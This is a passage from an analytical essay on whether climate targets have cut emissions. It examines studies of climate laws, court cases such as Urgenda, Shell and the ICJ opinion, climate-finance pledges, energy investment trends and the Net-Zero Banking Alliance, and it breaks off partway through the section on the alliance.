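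An act of parliament lowered carbon intensity by about 2.5% in the long run, while executive orders, which governments issue on their own authority, had no significant effect. Eskander and Fankhauser had suspected this because many executive orders are mainly aspirational. Laws also had a larger effect in countries with a strong rule of law. They estimate that a new law cuts emissions by 2.4% in the best-governed country in the sample and by as little as 0.3% in the worst-governed.

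These results favour the view that putting a promise into law makes it more effective, but the totals are probably too high. The study counts every law as one, whether it taxes coal or requires a label on refrigerators, so it gives the UK Climate Change Act the same effect as any other act of parliament. It also adds EU laws to each member country's count, and the EU passed 31 of them in those years. At 1.79% each, those laws alone would imply that members' emissions would eventually have been 74% higher without them. That is hard to believe when Bayer and Aklin put the saving from the EU's carbon market, its best-known climate policy, at 3.8%. The main findings held when the researchers left EU laws out of the national counts, so the problem may affect the size of the effect more than its direction.

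Public concern about the climate could also explain part of the result, as in the Kyoto studies, since it may lead to both more laws and lower emissions. The study adjusts for lasting differences between countries, but that doesn't capture changes in public concern over time.

A later *Guest post* on climatechange.ie applied the same method to the G7 group of rich countries. Their emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 1999 and 2019, and the post attributed 1.3 billion of that to climate laws. Most of the effect came after 2009, once laws such as the UK Act were in force. But the financial crisis and the American switch from coal to gas happened in the same years, so attributing nearly nine-tenths of the fall to climate laws seems generous.

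### Looking for sudden drops

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) first looked for sudden drops in emissions, then checked which policies might have caused them.

Researchers used emissions data for buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries that together produce about 81% of world emissions. For each sector, an algorithm searched for years when a country's emissions dropped sharply relative to similar countries, after adjusting for growth, population, weather and the country's own trend. The researchers then searched an OECD database of about 1,500 policies from 1998 to 2022 for any that the country's government had adopted or tightened within about two years of each drop.

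The search found only 69 large drops, and 63 of them occurred close in time to at least one policy. The average drop was 19% of the sector's emissions. Together, the successful policies saved between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the savings that Eskander and Fankhauser credit to climate laws for 2016 alone.

The two studies' results differ partly because their methods detect different kinds of change. The newer study could detect only drops of at least 4.5–13%, so it could miss a policy that lowers emissions by 1% a year for fifteen years. It therefore doesn't show that more than 1,400 policies failed. The older study can detect gradual change, but it is more likely to attribute change to laws when it had other causes.

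A policy can coincide with a drop in emissions by chance. The 1,500 policies are spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, or roughly one every three years in each sector of each country, so a drop that had nothing to do with policy would often occur close to one. A match is more convincing where other research points to the same policy, as it does for British electricity.

### Was it the target or the carbon price?

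Stechemesser and colleagues found two drops in British power-sector emissions, in 2015 and 2016. In 2013 the government had introduced a carbon price floor, a minimum price that power companies had to pay for their emissions. Earlier studies attributed most of the decline to it. But Britain was also subsidizing renewable power and tightening air pollution standards, and the government had announced that it would phase out coal.

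In most cases across the 41 countries, a policy was followed by a larger drop in emissions when a government combined it with others. Bans and phase-outs in buildings, for example, came with an average drop of 32% when combined with other policies and 13% alone. Taxes, including carbon prices, were the exception, doing about as well or better on their own. But the researchers found no large drop from pricing in developing countries' electricity sectors, which the OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) attributes partly to prices that were too low.

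The British coal plants closed because of prices, rules and competition from other sources of power. A target contributed to the closures only if, without it, the government would have skipped, delayed or weakened some of the policies behind them. Suppose a carbon price cuts power-sector emissions by 20%, and a legal target raises the chance of a government adopting that policy from 50% to 75%. The target's expected effect is then a 5% cut, a quarter of the carbon price's effect.

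Nobody has measured those probabilities for Britain. The Act probably raised them, since ministers needed policies that would meet the carbon budgets. But the government also wanted the revenue from a carbon price, and EU law required more renewable energy whatever Parliament had decided in 2008.

The EU offers a rough comparison because it has two kinds of legal limit. Power stations and heavy industry must buy or hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. For most other sectors, such as road transport, buildings and farming, each member government has a legal target and decides how to meet it. In 2025 emissions fell by about 2% in the sectors that need allowances and hardly changed in the others, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026). Nine governments are not on course for their 2030 targets. This suggests that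 a limit works better when it applies directly to the companies that emit, though it is also easier to replace a coal plant than to change how millions of people heat their homes.

If policies produce most of the cuts in emissions, the recent slowdown in new ones is a bad sign. The OECD, which tracks climate policies across countries, found that climate action grew by only 1% in 2024 and that growth has been slow since 2021. It no longer attributes the slowdown to the pandemic and now describes it as a loss of momentum.

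### Whose pledges experts believe

In a survey published in 2022, David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg asked more than 800 climate negotiators and scientists how ambitious various countries' Paris pledges were and whether the governments would honour them.

The experts rated Europe's pledges the most ambitious and credible. China, Australia, South Africa and India followed, while the United States and Brazil came last for credibility, according to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*. The American score was low partly because the researchers ran the survey in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. Victor also blamed the country's habit of reversing its climate policy from one president to the next.

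The quality of a country's government institutions best explained the credibility of its climate goals, while how much it stood to lose from climate change or from giving up fossil fuels explained little. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals*, an article by members of the research team, argues that investors in expensive projects need policies that stay stable for years, and that good institutions provide them. This fits Eskander and Fankhauser's finding that climate laws achieve more where the rule of law is strong.

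The people surveyed also rated the boldest pledges as the most credible, which surprised the researchers because theory suggested that governments free to promise anything would promise too much. But the same people judged both ambition and credibility, and someone who thinks well of a government is likely to rate it highly on both. When the researchers used an independent measure of ambition, based on what each country would have to do to limit warming to 1.5°C, the more ambitious pledges looked less credible.

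Expert opinion also doesn't show what governments did. Negotiators were more optimistic about their own countries than scientists were, perhaps because they knew more or had helped write the pledges. The experts ranked China second, but its carbon intensity has since fallen more slowly than its pledge implied.

### When a legal target starts to cost

A 2019 law required Scotland to cut emissions to 75% below 1990 levels by 2030, a stricter target than the rest of Britain's. By 2024 emissions were 50.5% below 1990 levels, after falling only 1% that year, according to BusinessGreen's *Scotland confirms it has halved greenhouse gas emissions since 1990* (2026). Meeting the 2030 target from there would have required cuts of nearly 11% a year.

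The Scottish government gave up the 2030 target in April 2024, after the Climate Change Committee had judged it out of reach. The Scottish Parliament later replaced it with five-year carbon budgets and kept the goal of net zero by 2045. The law had not produced the policies the target needed, but it made the retreat public because ministers had to ask Parliament to change the law. The decision angered the Scottish Greens, who were in government with the Scottish National Party. A week later their alliance ended, and the first minister, Humza Yousaf, resigned within days. Abandoning the target clearly damaged the government, though other disputes also contributed to these events.

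In New Zealand, the cost would have fallen on farmers. A 2019 law set a target to cut methane from livestock and waste to 24–47% below 2017 levels by 2050. In October 2025, the government decided to lower the range to 14–24%, so the top of the new range is the bottom of the old one. It also ruled out a tax on farm methane.

The EU made its next target easier to meet without changing the headline number. Its governments agreed in late 2025 to cut net emissions to 90% below 1990 levels by 2040, but to let foreign credits supply up to five percentage points of the cut. Europe's own net emissions could then be 15% of their 1990 level instead of 10%, which is 50% more. This makes no difference to the climate if the credits pay for real cuts elsewhere, but Kyoto's offset scheme had trouble ensuring that they did.

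Some governments have repealed their climate laws. Canada repealed its Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in 2012, and in 2014 Australia repealed its Clean Energy Act, which had put a price on carbon. Eskander and Fankhauser mention both as reversals.

Britain's Climate Change Act could be next. MPs voted for the original bill overwhelmingly, according to BusinessGreen's *MPs vote through Climate Change Bill*, and nobody objected when the Commons approved net zero in 2019, as Cuff reported in *Net zero law passes Commons without any objections*. But on 24 June 2026, when the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget, for 2038–2042, by 329 votes to 93, all 85 Conservatives and all six Reform UK members who voted opposed it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

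The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act if her party wins the next election. Ward's *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025) disputed the case for repeal. Reform UK, now a major force in British politics, also campaigns against net zero (Carbon Brief, *Factcheck*, 2026). In September 2026 the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie brought a motion for repeal (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Backbench proposals like this rarely become law without government support.

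Claire Coutinho, a Conservative MP and former energy secretary, argues that "Net Zero isn't working for Britain, and it's not working for the climate". Watts Up With That?, a blog opposed to most climate policy, reposted her article in *Energy is Prosperity* (2026). Her claim about the climate is hard to reconcile with a halving of British emissions, unless she means that Britain is too small to matter or has moved its emissions abroad. A more serious dispute is whether the policies are worth what they cost households, which the fall in emissions can't show.

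The Act survived a change of party, lasting through 14 years of Conservative-led government. But those governments supported its aims, and no government has yet wanted to repeal it. A British government with a majority could do so with an ordinary act of Parliament. A company planning a power plant for the late 2030s therefore has to guess the results of at least two general elections due before the seventh carbon budget begins.

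## Whether courts have made targets bind

Campaigners can ask a judge to enforce a climate law until parliament repeals it. They have also gone to court over goals that no law obliged a government to meet, and those cases are a harder test of whether a declaration can bind the people who made it.

A judge can't order one country to keep the whole world below 2°C, but a temperature goal can be evidence of what an existing legal duty requires, even if the goal creates no duty itself. Most legal systems contain broad duties, such as a duty to take reasonable care not to harm others or to protect people's lives, but these don't specify how far emissions must fall. Suppose a government has agreed that warming above 2°C is dangerous and has accepted scientists' estimates of the cuts needed to avoid it. If it plans much smaller cuts, a campaigner can argue that it is failing to take care by its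 own standard.

### The Dutch order to cut emissions by 25%

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, was the first to win an order of this kind. In November 2012 it asked the Dutch prime minister to cut national emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. The government refused, and Urgenda sued on behalf of 886 citizens. In June 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%, relying on the duty of care in Dutch law. Two higher courts upheld the order, the second in December 2019, but they relied instead on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

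The two sides agreed that emissions eventually had to fall almost to zero but disagreed about how fast, according to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' summary, *Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%* (2019). The government was working towards the EU's 20% target. It argued that no law required it to do more and that a court order would interfere with its control of policy, according to a case note from the Peace Palace Library.

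The 25% figure came from a 2007 report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, which found that rich countries as a group would need to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 for a reasonable chance of staying below 2°C. Governments had referred to such estimates in UN decisions, the EU had offered to cut more if others did the same, and Dutch negotiators had pressed for ambitious collective goals. The Supreme Court used these statements as evidence of what the country's duties required. The judges chose the bottom of the range and let the government decide how to reach it. The first ruling came six months before the Paris Agreement, so it used the 2°C goal. Governments had added the 1.5°C goal by the time of the appeals, which made 25% look like a bare minimum.

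This reasoning is weakest where it moves from a group of countries to a single one. The IPCC's range described what rich countries needed to do together and didn't specify the Netherlands' share. Van der Schyff (2020), in *The Urgenda Case in the Netherlands on Climate Change*, also found gaps in the courts' legal reasoning, which relied heavily on international law.

### What the order achieved

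The order applied at once, despite the appeals, but the government took no measures to carry it out until 2019. Dutch emissions in 2020 were 25.5% below 1990 levels, according to official figures. In *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, lists the judgment as implemented.

In *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change* (2023), the law professor Benoit Mayer estimated how much of that cut the order had caused. He compared the measures the government took because of the case with what would probably have happened otherwise, and estimated that the measures lowered emissions in 2020 by about 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6% of the 1990 level.

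Nearly all of that came from closing one coal plant, Hemweg, at the end of 2019 instead of 2024. The plant emitted about 2.4 million tonnes in 2019. Mayer assumed that its emissions would have halved in 2020 even if it had stayed open, because those of a similar Dutch plant did.

Total Dutch emissions fell by 9% in 2020. The pandemic reduced travel, which cut transport emissions by 15%. Gas was unusually cheap and replaced coal, which helped cut emissions from the energy industry by 16%. In 2021 gas prices rose, the economy recovered and the winter was cold. Emissions rose to an estimated 23.9% below 1990 levels, so the country was over the limit again.

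The Netherlands may still have met the target only because of the order. Emissions in 2020 were 164.3 million tonnes, and a 25% cut allowed 165.4 million. Without the 1.3 million tonne cut that Mayer attributes to the order, emissions would have been 165.6 million, just over the limit. But the margin of error in the national figures is far larger than that difference, and Mayer puts the chance that the country actually met the target at 69%.

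Mayer also estimated the effect over the whole decade, including emissions that moved abroad.

| Change in emissions, in millions of tonnes | Netherlands, 2020 | Netherlands, 2020–2029 | World, 2020–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the Hemweg plant early | −1.23 | −3.53 | −0.76 |
| Extra subsidies for renewable energy | −0.01 | −1.62 | −1.20 |
| Tax on burning foreign waste | −0.03 | −0.81 | +2.72 |
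| Biofuel in river and canal shipping | none | −0.68 | −0.46 |
| Total | −1.27 | −6.65 | +0.31 |

When Hemweg closed, the Netherlands imported more electricity, some of it from less efficient German coal plants. The waste tax did more harm. Dutch incinerators had been burning British rubbish for energy, and the tax sent some of that rubbish to British landfills, where it gives off methane as it rots.

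Mayer concludes that the case probably increased world emissions slightly. That conclusion depends on the waste tax, without which the other three measures would have cut world emissions by about 2.4 million tonnes. It also depends on how many emission allowances other European companies used once Dutch plants no longer needed them, which researchers dispute. The finding of a small effect in 2020 is more secure, because the measures saved only about 2.4 million tonnes that year even if Hemweg would otherwise have kept running at its 2019 level.

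The calculation leaves out effects that are harder to trace. After the first ruling, the share of Dutch people who called climate change a very serious problem rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 points across the EU. Mayer found no clear sign that this concern produced stronger policy. The Dutch parliament passed a climate law in 2019, but so did several other European parliaments around the same time.

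The order bound the government, which closed a working coal plant five years early and spent more on subsidies. Urgenda put the cost of the measures at €2 billion. If that figure covers the same four measures, each tonne cut in the Netherlands cost about €300. So a court can make a government pay a lot for a small cut in emissions, especially when the government waits four years and then needs measures that work quickly.

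### Rulings that require a plan

Most judges who have ruled against governments have not set an emissions figure themselves. A Brussels appeal court was an exception in 2023, when it ordered Belgian authorities to cut emissions by 55% by 2030. In 2021 a Paris tribunal ordered the French state to make up for about 15 million tonnes of excess emissions, but it was enforcing a limit that France had set for itself.

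In *Neubauer v Germany* (2021), young people challenged a German law that set detailed emissions limits only up to 2030. The Constitutional Court ruled that the lack of detailed limits after 2030 was unlawful, because if Germany used up most of its remaining carbon budget by then, later cuts would have to be so steep that they would severely restrict people's freedom. The judges used the Paris temperature goal as a guide to the size of that budget. But they refused to set a new target and told parliament to specify how emissions would fall after 2030.

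Parliament did more than the court had asked. Within months it raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65% below 1990 levels and moved the date for net zero from 2050 to 2045. The ruling clearly prompted the new law, though an election was approaching and the EU had just raised its own target. But the ruling didn't stop parliament from weakening enforcement in 2024 by dropping a rule that had forced individual ministries to act when their sectors exceeded their yearly limits.

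The European Court of Human Rights went further in April 2024, in *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*. An association of older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy left them exposed to dangerous heat. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), a yearly review from the London School of Economics, reports that the court required governments to set a national carbon budget, or an equivalent, and targets consistent with 1.5°C. The court didn't tell Switzerland how many tonnes it could emit. Two months later the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

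Judges have trouble enforcing even an order that sets a numerical target. Mayer points out that nobody can be sure a country will miss its target until the target year is over, and reliable figures come later. A fine would ultimately fall on taxpayers, the people the case was meant to protect. Judges could demand larger cuts later to make up the shortfall, but a government could miss those too. Setzer and Higham find from evidence in South Korea and New York State that judgments change policy only if politicians keep working on them and lawyers keep pressing.

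Campaigners have had more immediate effects by challenging individual projects. In Australia, a local group sued over a 22-year extension of the Mount Pleasant coal mine. An appeal court ruled the approval invalid in 2025 because planners hadn't considered how climate change would affect the surrounding area. *Two High Courts Grapple With Climate Accountability* (Merner, 2026), written for a campaign organization, reports that Australia's High Court also ruled for the group in October 2026. Such rulings can delay a mine and make it more expensive, but officials can often approve a project again after a better assessment.

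Governments can also satisfy a court by doing very little. New Zealand's Supreme Court agreed that ministers must consider climate change before allowing oil and gas exploration, but it found that the minister had done enough by considering general advice about moving away from fossil fuels.

### Shell and other companies

In 2021 the Hague court that had first ruled for Urgenda applied similar reasoning to a company. In a case brought by Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, it ordered Shell to cut emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's products. Burning typically accounts for 70–90% of an oil product's total emissions.

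An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. The judges agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but couldn't determine a precise percentage, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Milieudefensie (2026) stresses that Shell already has this duty, while Shell stresses that the court rejected all the group's claims.

The judges in the Urgenda case had faced the same difficulty, because no treaty set a figure for the Netherlands alone. But the IPCC had estimated a range of emissions cuts for rich countries, and the Dutch government had taken part in the decisions that referred to that range. The appeal judges in the Shell case had no comparable figure for a single oil company.

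Shell also argues that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Its chief executive has said a ruling wouldn't reduce customers' demand for petrol, diesel or gas. This is the leakage problem again, since drivers could buy the same petrol from a competitor. The argument is weaker if the competitor can't easily supply more, or if judges apply the same duty to every large oil company.

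The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's case against Shell on 22 May 2026. Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment between April and September 2027, which would leave Shell less than four years to meet a 2030 target. Milieudefensie has filed a second suit over Shell's plans to produce more gas (NL Times, *New lawsuit against Shell as oil and gas giant takes step to*, 2026).

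Setzer and Higham counted 25 cases worldwide that, like the first Shell case, try to change how a whole company operates, and 43 that seek damages for a company's contribution to climate change. None had produced a lasting order to change behaviour or pay when their review was published in June 2026. According to Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, a Paris court ruled on the day the review came out that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers' use of its oil and gas, which is still far short of having to cut them.

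Companies are more likely to lose when the dispute is about their own climate claims. Campaigners have brought at least 226 cases over misleading climate claims, some against governments but most against companies, and have won more than 65% of those decided. In another Paris ruling, in October 2025, a court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its aim of carbon neutrality and its role in the energy transition. Such cases make it risky for a company to announce a target it isn't pursuing, though it can reduce that risk either by doing what it promised or by promising less.

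Suits can also lower a company's share price. Misato Sato and colleagues, in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2023), studied 108 climate suits against companies listed in the United States and Europe. They compared each company's share price after a filing or ruling with the price expected from its usual relation to the market. Companies lost about 0.4% of their value on average after a filing or an unfavourable ruling. For the largest fossil fuel and cement producers, an unfavourable ruling cost about 1.5%, or $3 billion for a company worth $200 billion. Investors evidently think these cases matter a little. But a company's shares can move that much on an ordinary day, and the study didn't test whether the companies then cut their emissions.

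### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. Vulnerable countries frustrated by slow negotiations had requested it. The advisory opinion does not itself bind anyone, but it interprets treaties that bind the countries that joined them.

The court concluded that 1.5°C is now the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. The treaty's text gives more weight to "well below 2°C", but governments committed more firmly to 1.5°C at later summits. The court also held that countries are not completely free to choose the content of their NDCs, each of which must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the goal. Governments must also make a serious effort to carry out their pledges, which includes regulating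 private companies. A state that fails in these duties breaks international law and may owe compensation to countries it has harmed.

This makes the Paris Agreement more demanding than many readers had thought, because they assumed each government could pledge whatever it liked. A country still complies if it tries hard and misses its target, but it may breach the agreement by deliberately setting an easy one. But the court didn't say what share of the effort each country owes, so a claimant would still have to persuade a judge that a particular pledge was too small.

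In May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. China voted in favour, while the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those against. The resolution urges governments to meet the 1.5°C goal and asks the UN Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance, but it imposes no penalties. Six months later, governments at the Antalya summit still couldn't agree on guidance for NDCs.

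National courts have used the opinion more directly. In January 2026 a Dutch court ruled that the Netherlands had violated the rights of people on Bonaire, a Caribbean island it governs. The court ordered the state to bring its emissions policy into line with international standards and to carry out a plan by 2030 to protect the island from climate change. The ruling was the first to assess a country's targets using both the ICJ's opinion and the Swiss judgment. The government has appealed.

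In February a Brazilian judge cited the ICJ's opinion when ordering a man who had illegally cleared rainforest to restore 145 hectares and pay about $423,000 for the damage to the climate. Brazil already had laws against the clearing, so the opinion may have made little difference to the result. Setzer and Higham say courts have mostly used the opinion and two similar ones to support conclusions that already had a basis in domestic or regional law.

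### How often the suits succeed, and whom they reach

By the end of 2025, people had filed more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries, 249 of them that year. Setzer and Higham identified 215 cases against governments that had reached a country's highest court since 2015. More than half ended well for climate action. Cases against a government's overall climate policy succeeded less often, in 18 of 49. These counts don't measure changes in emissions, and they give a narrow ruling about a permit the same weight as an order to change a national target.

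Opponents of climate policy also go to court, and about 12% of the climate cases filed in 2025 aimed to prevent, delay or reverse climate action. In the United States, a federal judge struck down a New York law that would have made fossil fuel producers pay $75 billion for climate damage (Associated Press, *Judge Strikes Down New York's Plan to Charge Fossil-Fuel Producers $75B*, 2026). Climate campaigners also sue to protect existing policy. The Grantham Research Institute (2026) found that about 20% of American climate cases filed in 2025 tried to stop the government from dismantling rules or freezing funds, compared with 13% during Donald Trump's first term.

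Politicians can also protect companies from being sued. A bill in the US Congress would end existing climate suits against companies, and New Zealand's government has announced plans for similar protection. The US Supreme Court is considering whether such suits can go ahead, in a case that Boulder County, Colorado, brought against the oil company Suncor. At the hearing in October, the justices seemed reluctant to declare the suits unconstitutional but doubted that they could succeed, according to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*.

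Courts can bind only the governments and companies within their jurisdiction. Campaigners have won important cases against governments in Europe, Latin America and parts of Asia, including India and South Korea. The United States has far more climate cases than any other country, but its federal courts make it hard for citizens to challenge national policy. Russia has been outside the European human rights system since 2022, so the Swiss judgment doesn't apply there. Even if Dutch judges eventually order Shell to cut its sales, Saudi Arabia's state oil company could sell to the same customers, because Dutch courts have no power over it.

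## Whether targets moved money and companies

Banks and investors fund oil wells and wind farms across borders, so if climate targets changed what they were willing to fund, the effect would reach countries where courts have done nothing. People who say that targets "moved money" may mean that rich governments gave poorer ones more help, that private investors switched from fossil fuels to clean energy, or that companies with targets cut their own emissions. The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

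### The $100 billion promise

Rich countries promised at Copenhagen to mobilize $100 billion a year by 2020, and later extended the goal to 2025. They first reached it in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

Governments could count much more than their own aid because the target was to "mobilize" money. Direct public spending by rich countries came to about $44 billion in 2024, roughly a third of the total. Another $30.5 billion was private money that public bodies helped attract, for example by guaranteeing a loan. Most of the rest came through development banks. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* points out that most of the public money was loans. The OECD counts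 loans at face value, so a $100 million loan that a country repays with interest counts for as much as a $100 million gift.

Private money rose by $7.6 billion in 2024 while the total rose by $3.9 billion, so everything else must have fallen by $3.7 billion. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* objects to this shift. Private investors want a return, which a solar farm can provide by selling electricity but a sea wall can't. Adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change, received a quarter of the money in 2024, down from a third in 2020. Low-income countries received 7%.

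The OECD's count can't show how much of this money would have arrived without the promise. Some evidence suggests that promises guided budgets. Donor governments used to announce how much they would spend over several years, and Josh Gabbatiss of Carbon Brief found that their direct public spending in 2024 was close to the sum of those pledges. But finance ministries may have pledged what they already planned to spend.

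Nearly all of those pledges expired in 2025. Only five countries have announced new ones, and Britain is the only major donor among them. The new pledges total $11.7 billion a year for the rest of the decade, down from about $40 billion (Gabbatiss, 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*). Germany, France and Japan have not set out plans, and none are expected from the United States. Spending may fall by less, because governments can spend money they never pledged.

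The pledges lapsed even though a larger joint goal was in force. In 2024 governments agreed that climate finance for developing countries should reach $300 billion a year by 2035, and called for $1.3 trillion from all public and private sources. According to *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026), current funding is far short of both. It would have to grow by about 7.4% a year from its 2024 level to reach $300 billion, compared with growth of 2.9% in 2024.

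Experts told Gabbatiss that war, tight budgets and the rise of the far right make it harder for governments to pledge. The goal's design probably makes it harder too. Like the temperature goals, it sets no share for any one country, and Wuppertal Institut's *COP30 Report* warns that holding donors accountable will be difficult. The deadline is nine years away, and the first formal check on progress is due in 2028.

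At the Antalya summit in November, governments took no decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, Carbon Brief reported. The target was about three and a half times the 2024 figure. *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026), written for an advocacy group, reports that developing countries secured formal talks on finance through 2027 and 2028, although rich countries had resisted putting the subject on the agenda. The talks will produce workshops and annual reports but do not oblige anyone to pay.

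### Clean energy spending and its causes

The Paris Agreement also aims to make finance flows consistent with low emissions, and total spending has moved in that direction. Ten years ago the world invested 30% more in supplying fossil fuels than in generating, carrying and storing electricity. By 2025 it was investing about 50% more in electricity, according to IEA (2025). For 2026 the agency expects investment of $2.2 trillion in clean energy and $1.2 trillion in fossil fuels, including spending by governments and households as well as companies. The table gives some of the main items from IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026).

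| Expected investment in 2026 | Billions of dollars | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | about 665 | Growth has stalled |
| Electricity grids | nearly 550 | Up nearly 20% |
| Energy efficiency | about 350 | Little change |
| Oil | under 500 | Third yearly fall |
| Natural gas | 330 | Highest in a decade |
| Coal | 180 | Highest since 2012 |

Laurence Tubiana, one of the main architects of the Paris Agreement, says it "set in motion a shift towards clean energy that no country can now ignore", as quoted in Harvey's *Where Global Emissions Stand, 10 Years After The Paris Climate Agreement* (2025). The obvious rival explanation for this shift is price, since solar panels, electric vehicles and grid batteries cost about 80% less than in 2015, according to GreentechLead's *Global Energy Investment 2026* (2026). Targets helped make solar power cheap, as the German subsidies suggest,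 but the low price now gives investors a reason to buy panels even without a target.

Falling prices also make spending totals hard to interpret. After an 80% price cut, $1 billion buys as much equipment as $5 billion did before, so spending can fall while construction grows. Renewable investment fell in 2025, partly for this reason. According to Mining Day's *Fossil fuel spending to hit decade high as renewables growth falls*, the IEA attributed the drop in China's green spending to cheaper solar and wind power rather than a "deliberate pivot".

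Fossil fuel investment is a better test of whether investors expect governments to meet the temperature goals. A gas export terminal takes decades to pay for itself, so an investor who expected governments to keep warming below 2°C would hesitate to build one. Yet companies in the United States and Qatar are building many of them. Coal investment is at a 14-year high, and China accounts for almost 70% of spending on coal supply.

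The IEA attributes this year's choices to energy security. The conflict in the Middle East has effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and importing countries want energy they can produce at home, which means solar and nuclear power in some places and coal in others. Even the fall in oil investment is weak evidence that the targets influenced spending, because the agency attributes it to uncertainty about prices, slow projects and a shortage of drilling rigs.

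Some regions have also received little clean investment. Africa has 20% of the world's people but receives 2% of the money, according to IEA's *Global energy investment set to rise to $3.3 trillion in 2025* (2025). High interest rates in poor countries particularly hinder wind and solar power, because most of their cost comes at the start.

### Do polluters pay more to borrow?

Targets could also shift investment through the price of a loan, if banks charge polluters more because they expect a carbon tax. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, cite three studies, published between 2019 and 2023, that found polluters do pay more. One of them, by Altavilla and colleagues, found that banks with climate commitments charged an extra 1.55 basis points (0.0155 percentage points) to a company whose emissions intensity was one standard deviation higher, which is clearly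 dirtier than a typical borrower. On a $1 billion loan that is $155,000 a year, which is unlikely to determine whether a company builds a coal plant.

A larger surcharge still wouldn't prove that the targets worked. A bank might charge a coal company more because it expects a carbon tax or because it expects solar farms to take the company's customers. Both fears grew after 2015, so higher interest rates for polluters after the Paris Agreement could reflect either or both.

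Studies disagree on whether banks lend less to polluters. Some found cuts in lending to coal companies or high emitters, and others found none. Sastry and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to measurement. Because many companies don't report their emissions, researchers rely on estimates. Researchers also define a "polluting" company in different ways.

### Banks with and without pledges

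Sastry and colleagues avoided that problem by using the banks' own definitions. They studied the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks formed in 2021 with UN support. Its members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050, and to set targets for 2030 or sooner for the emissions of borrowers in the dirtiest sectors. Deutsche Bank, for example, chose oil and gas, power generation, transport and steel. The alliance could expel a bank that failed to report its progress, but had no clear penalty for missing a target.

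The researchers used European Central Bank records that cover almost all significant lending to companies in the euro area from 2018 to 2023. Of 331 banking groups, 34 had joined the alliance. These were mostly the largest groups, and before joining they had lent a larger share of their money than other banks had to mining, a category that includes oil, gas and coal.

Suppose a bank joins the alliance and then lends 5% less to oil companies and 1% more to everyone else, a gap of six percentage points. If banks outside the alliance show the same gap, oil companies were probably borrowing less anyway and the pledge made no difference. In their strictest test, the researchers compared banks lending to the same company in the same year, so a change in how much that company wanted to borrow couldn't explain the result.

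*Business as Usual* found no sign that the alliance's pledge moved lending away from the sectors that member banks had targeted, and could rule out a cut of more than 2.6%. Members were three percentage points more likely than other banks to take on a new customer in those sectors. An earlier version of the paper reported that members did reduce lending to their targeted sectors, but no differently from banks without a pledge, so anyone who looked only at members would have credited the alliance with the reduction.

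The study also tested banks' frequent claim that they prefer to keep polluting customers and help them change. Companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely to adopt an emissions target. The researchers also matched 844 companies to their verified emissions in the EU carbon market and found no significant cut among the members' borrowers. Members did not speed up their lending to renewable power projects after joining.

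The results for interest rates are less certain. In targeted sectors, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points. For mining companies, they estimated an increase of 0.24 points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.55. These companies paid 2.4% on average in 2018, so an extra half a point would have been noticeable.

The study also covers only about two years after most of the banks joined. Ten of the 34 had not yet set sector targets, and a bank can't easily cancel loans it has already made. Some banks may have planned to cut lending later in the decade. The banks did benefit from joining right away, though, because their environmental ratings from the agency MSCI rose by an average of 0.77 points on a ten-point scale.

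### Why the banking alliance collapsed

A bank that turns away an oil company loses the interest and fees, and the company may borrow from a competitor. An alliance could solve this problem if enough banks refused together. But competition law restricts agreements among rivals about which customers to serve, so a firmer joint commitment carries more legal risk.

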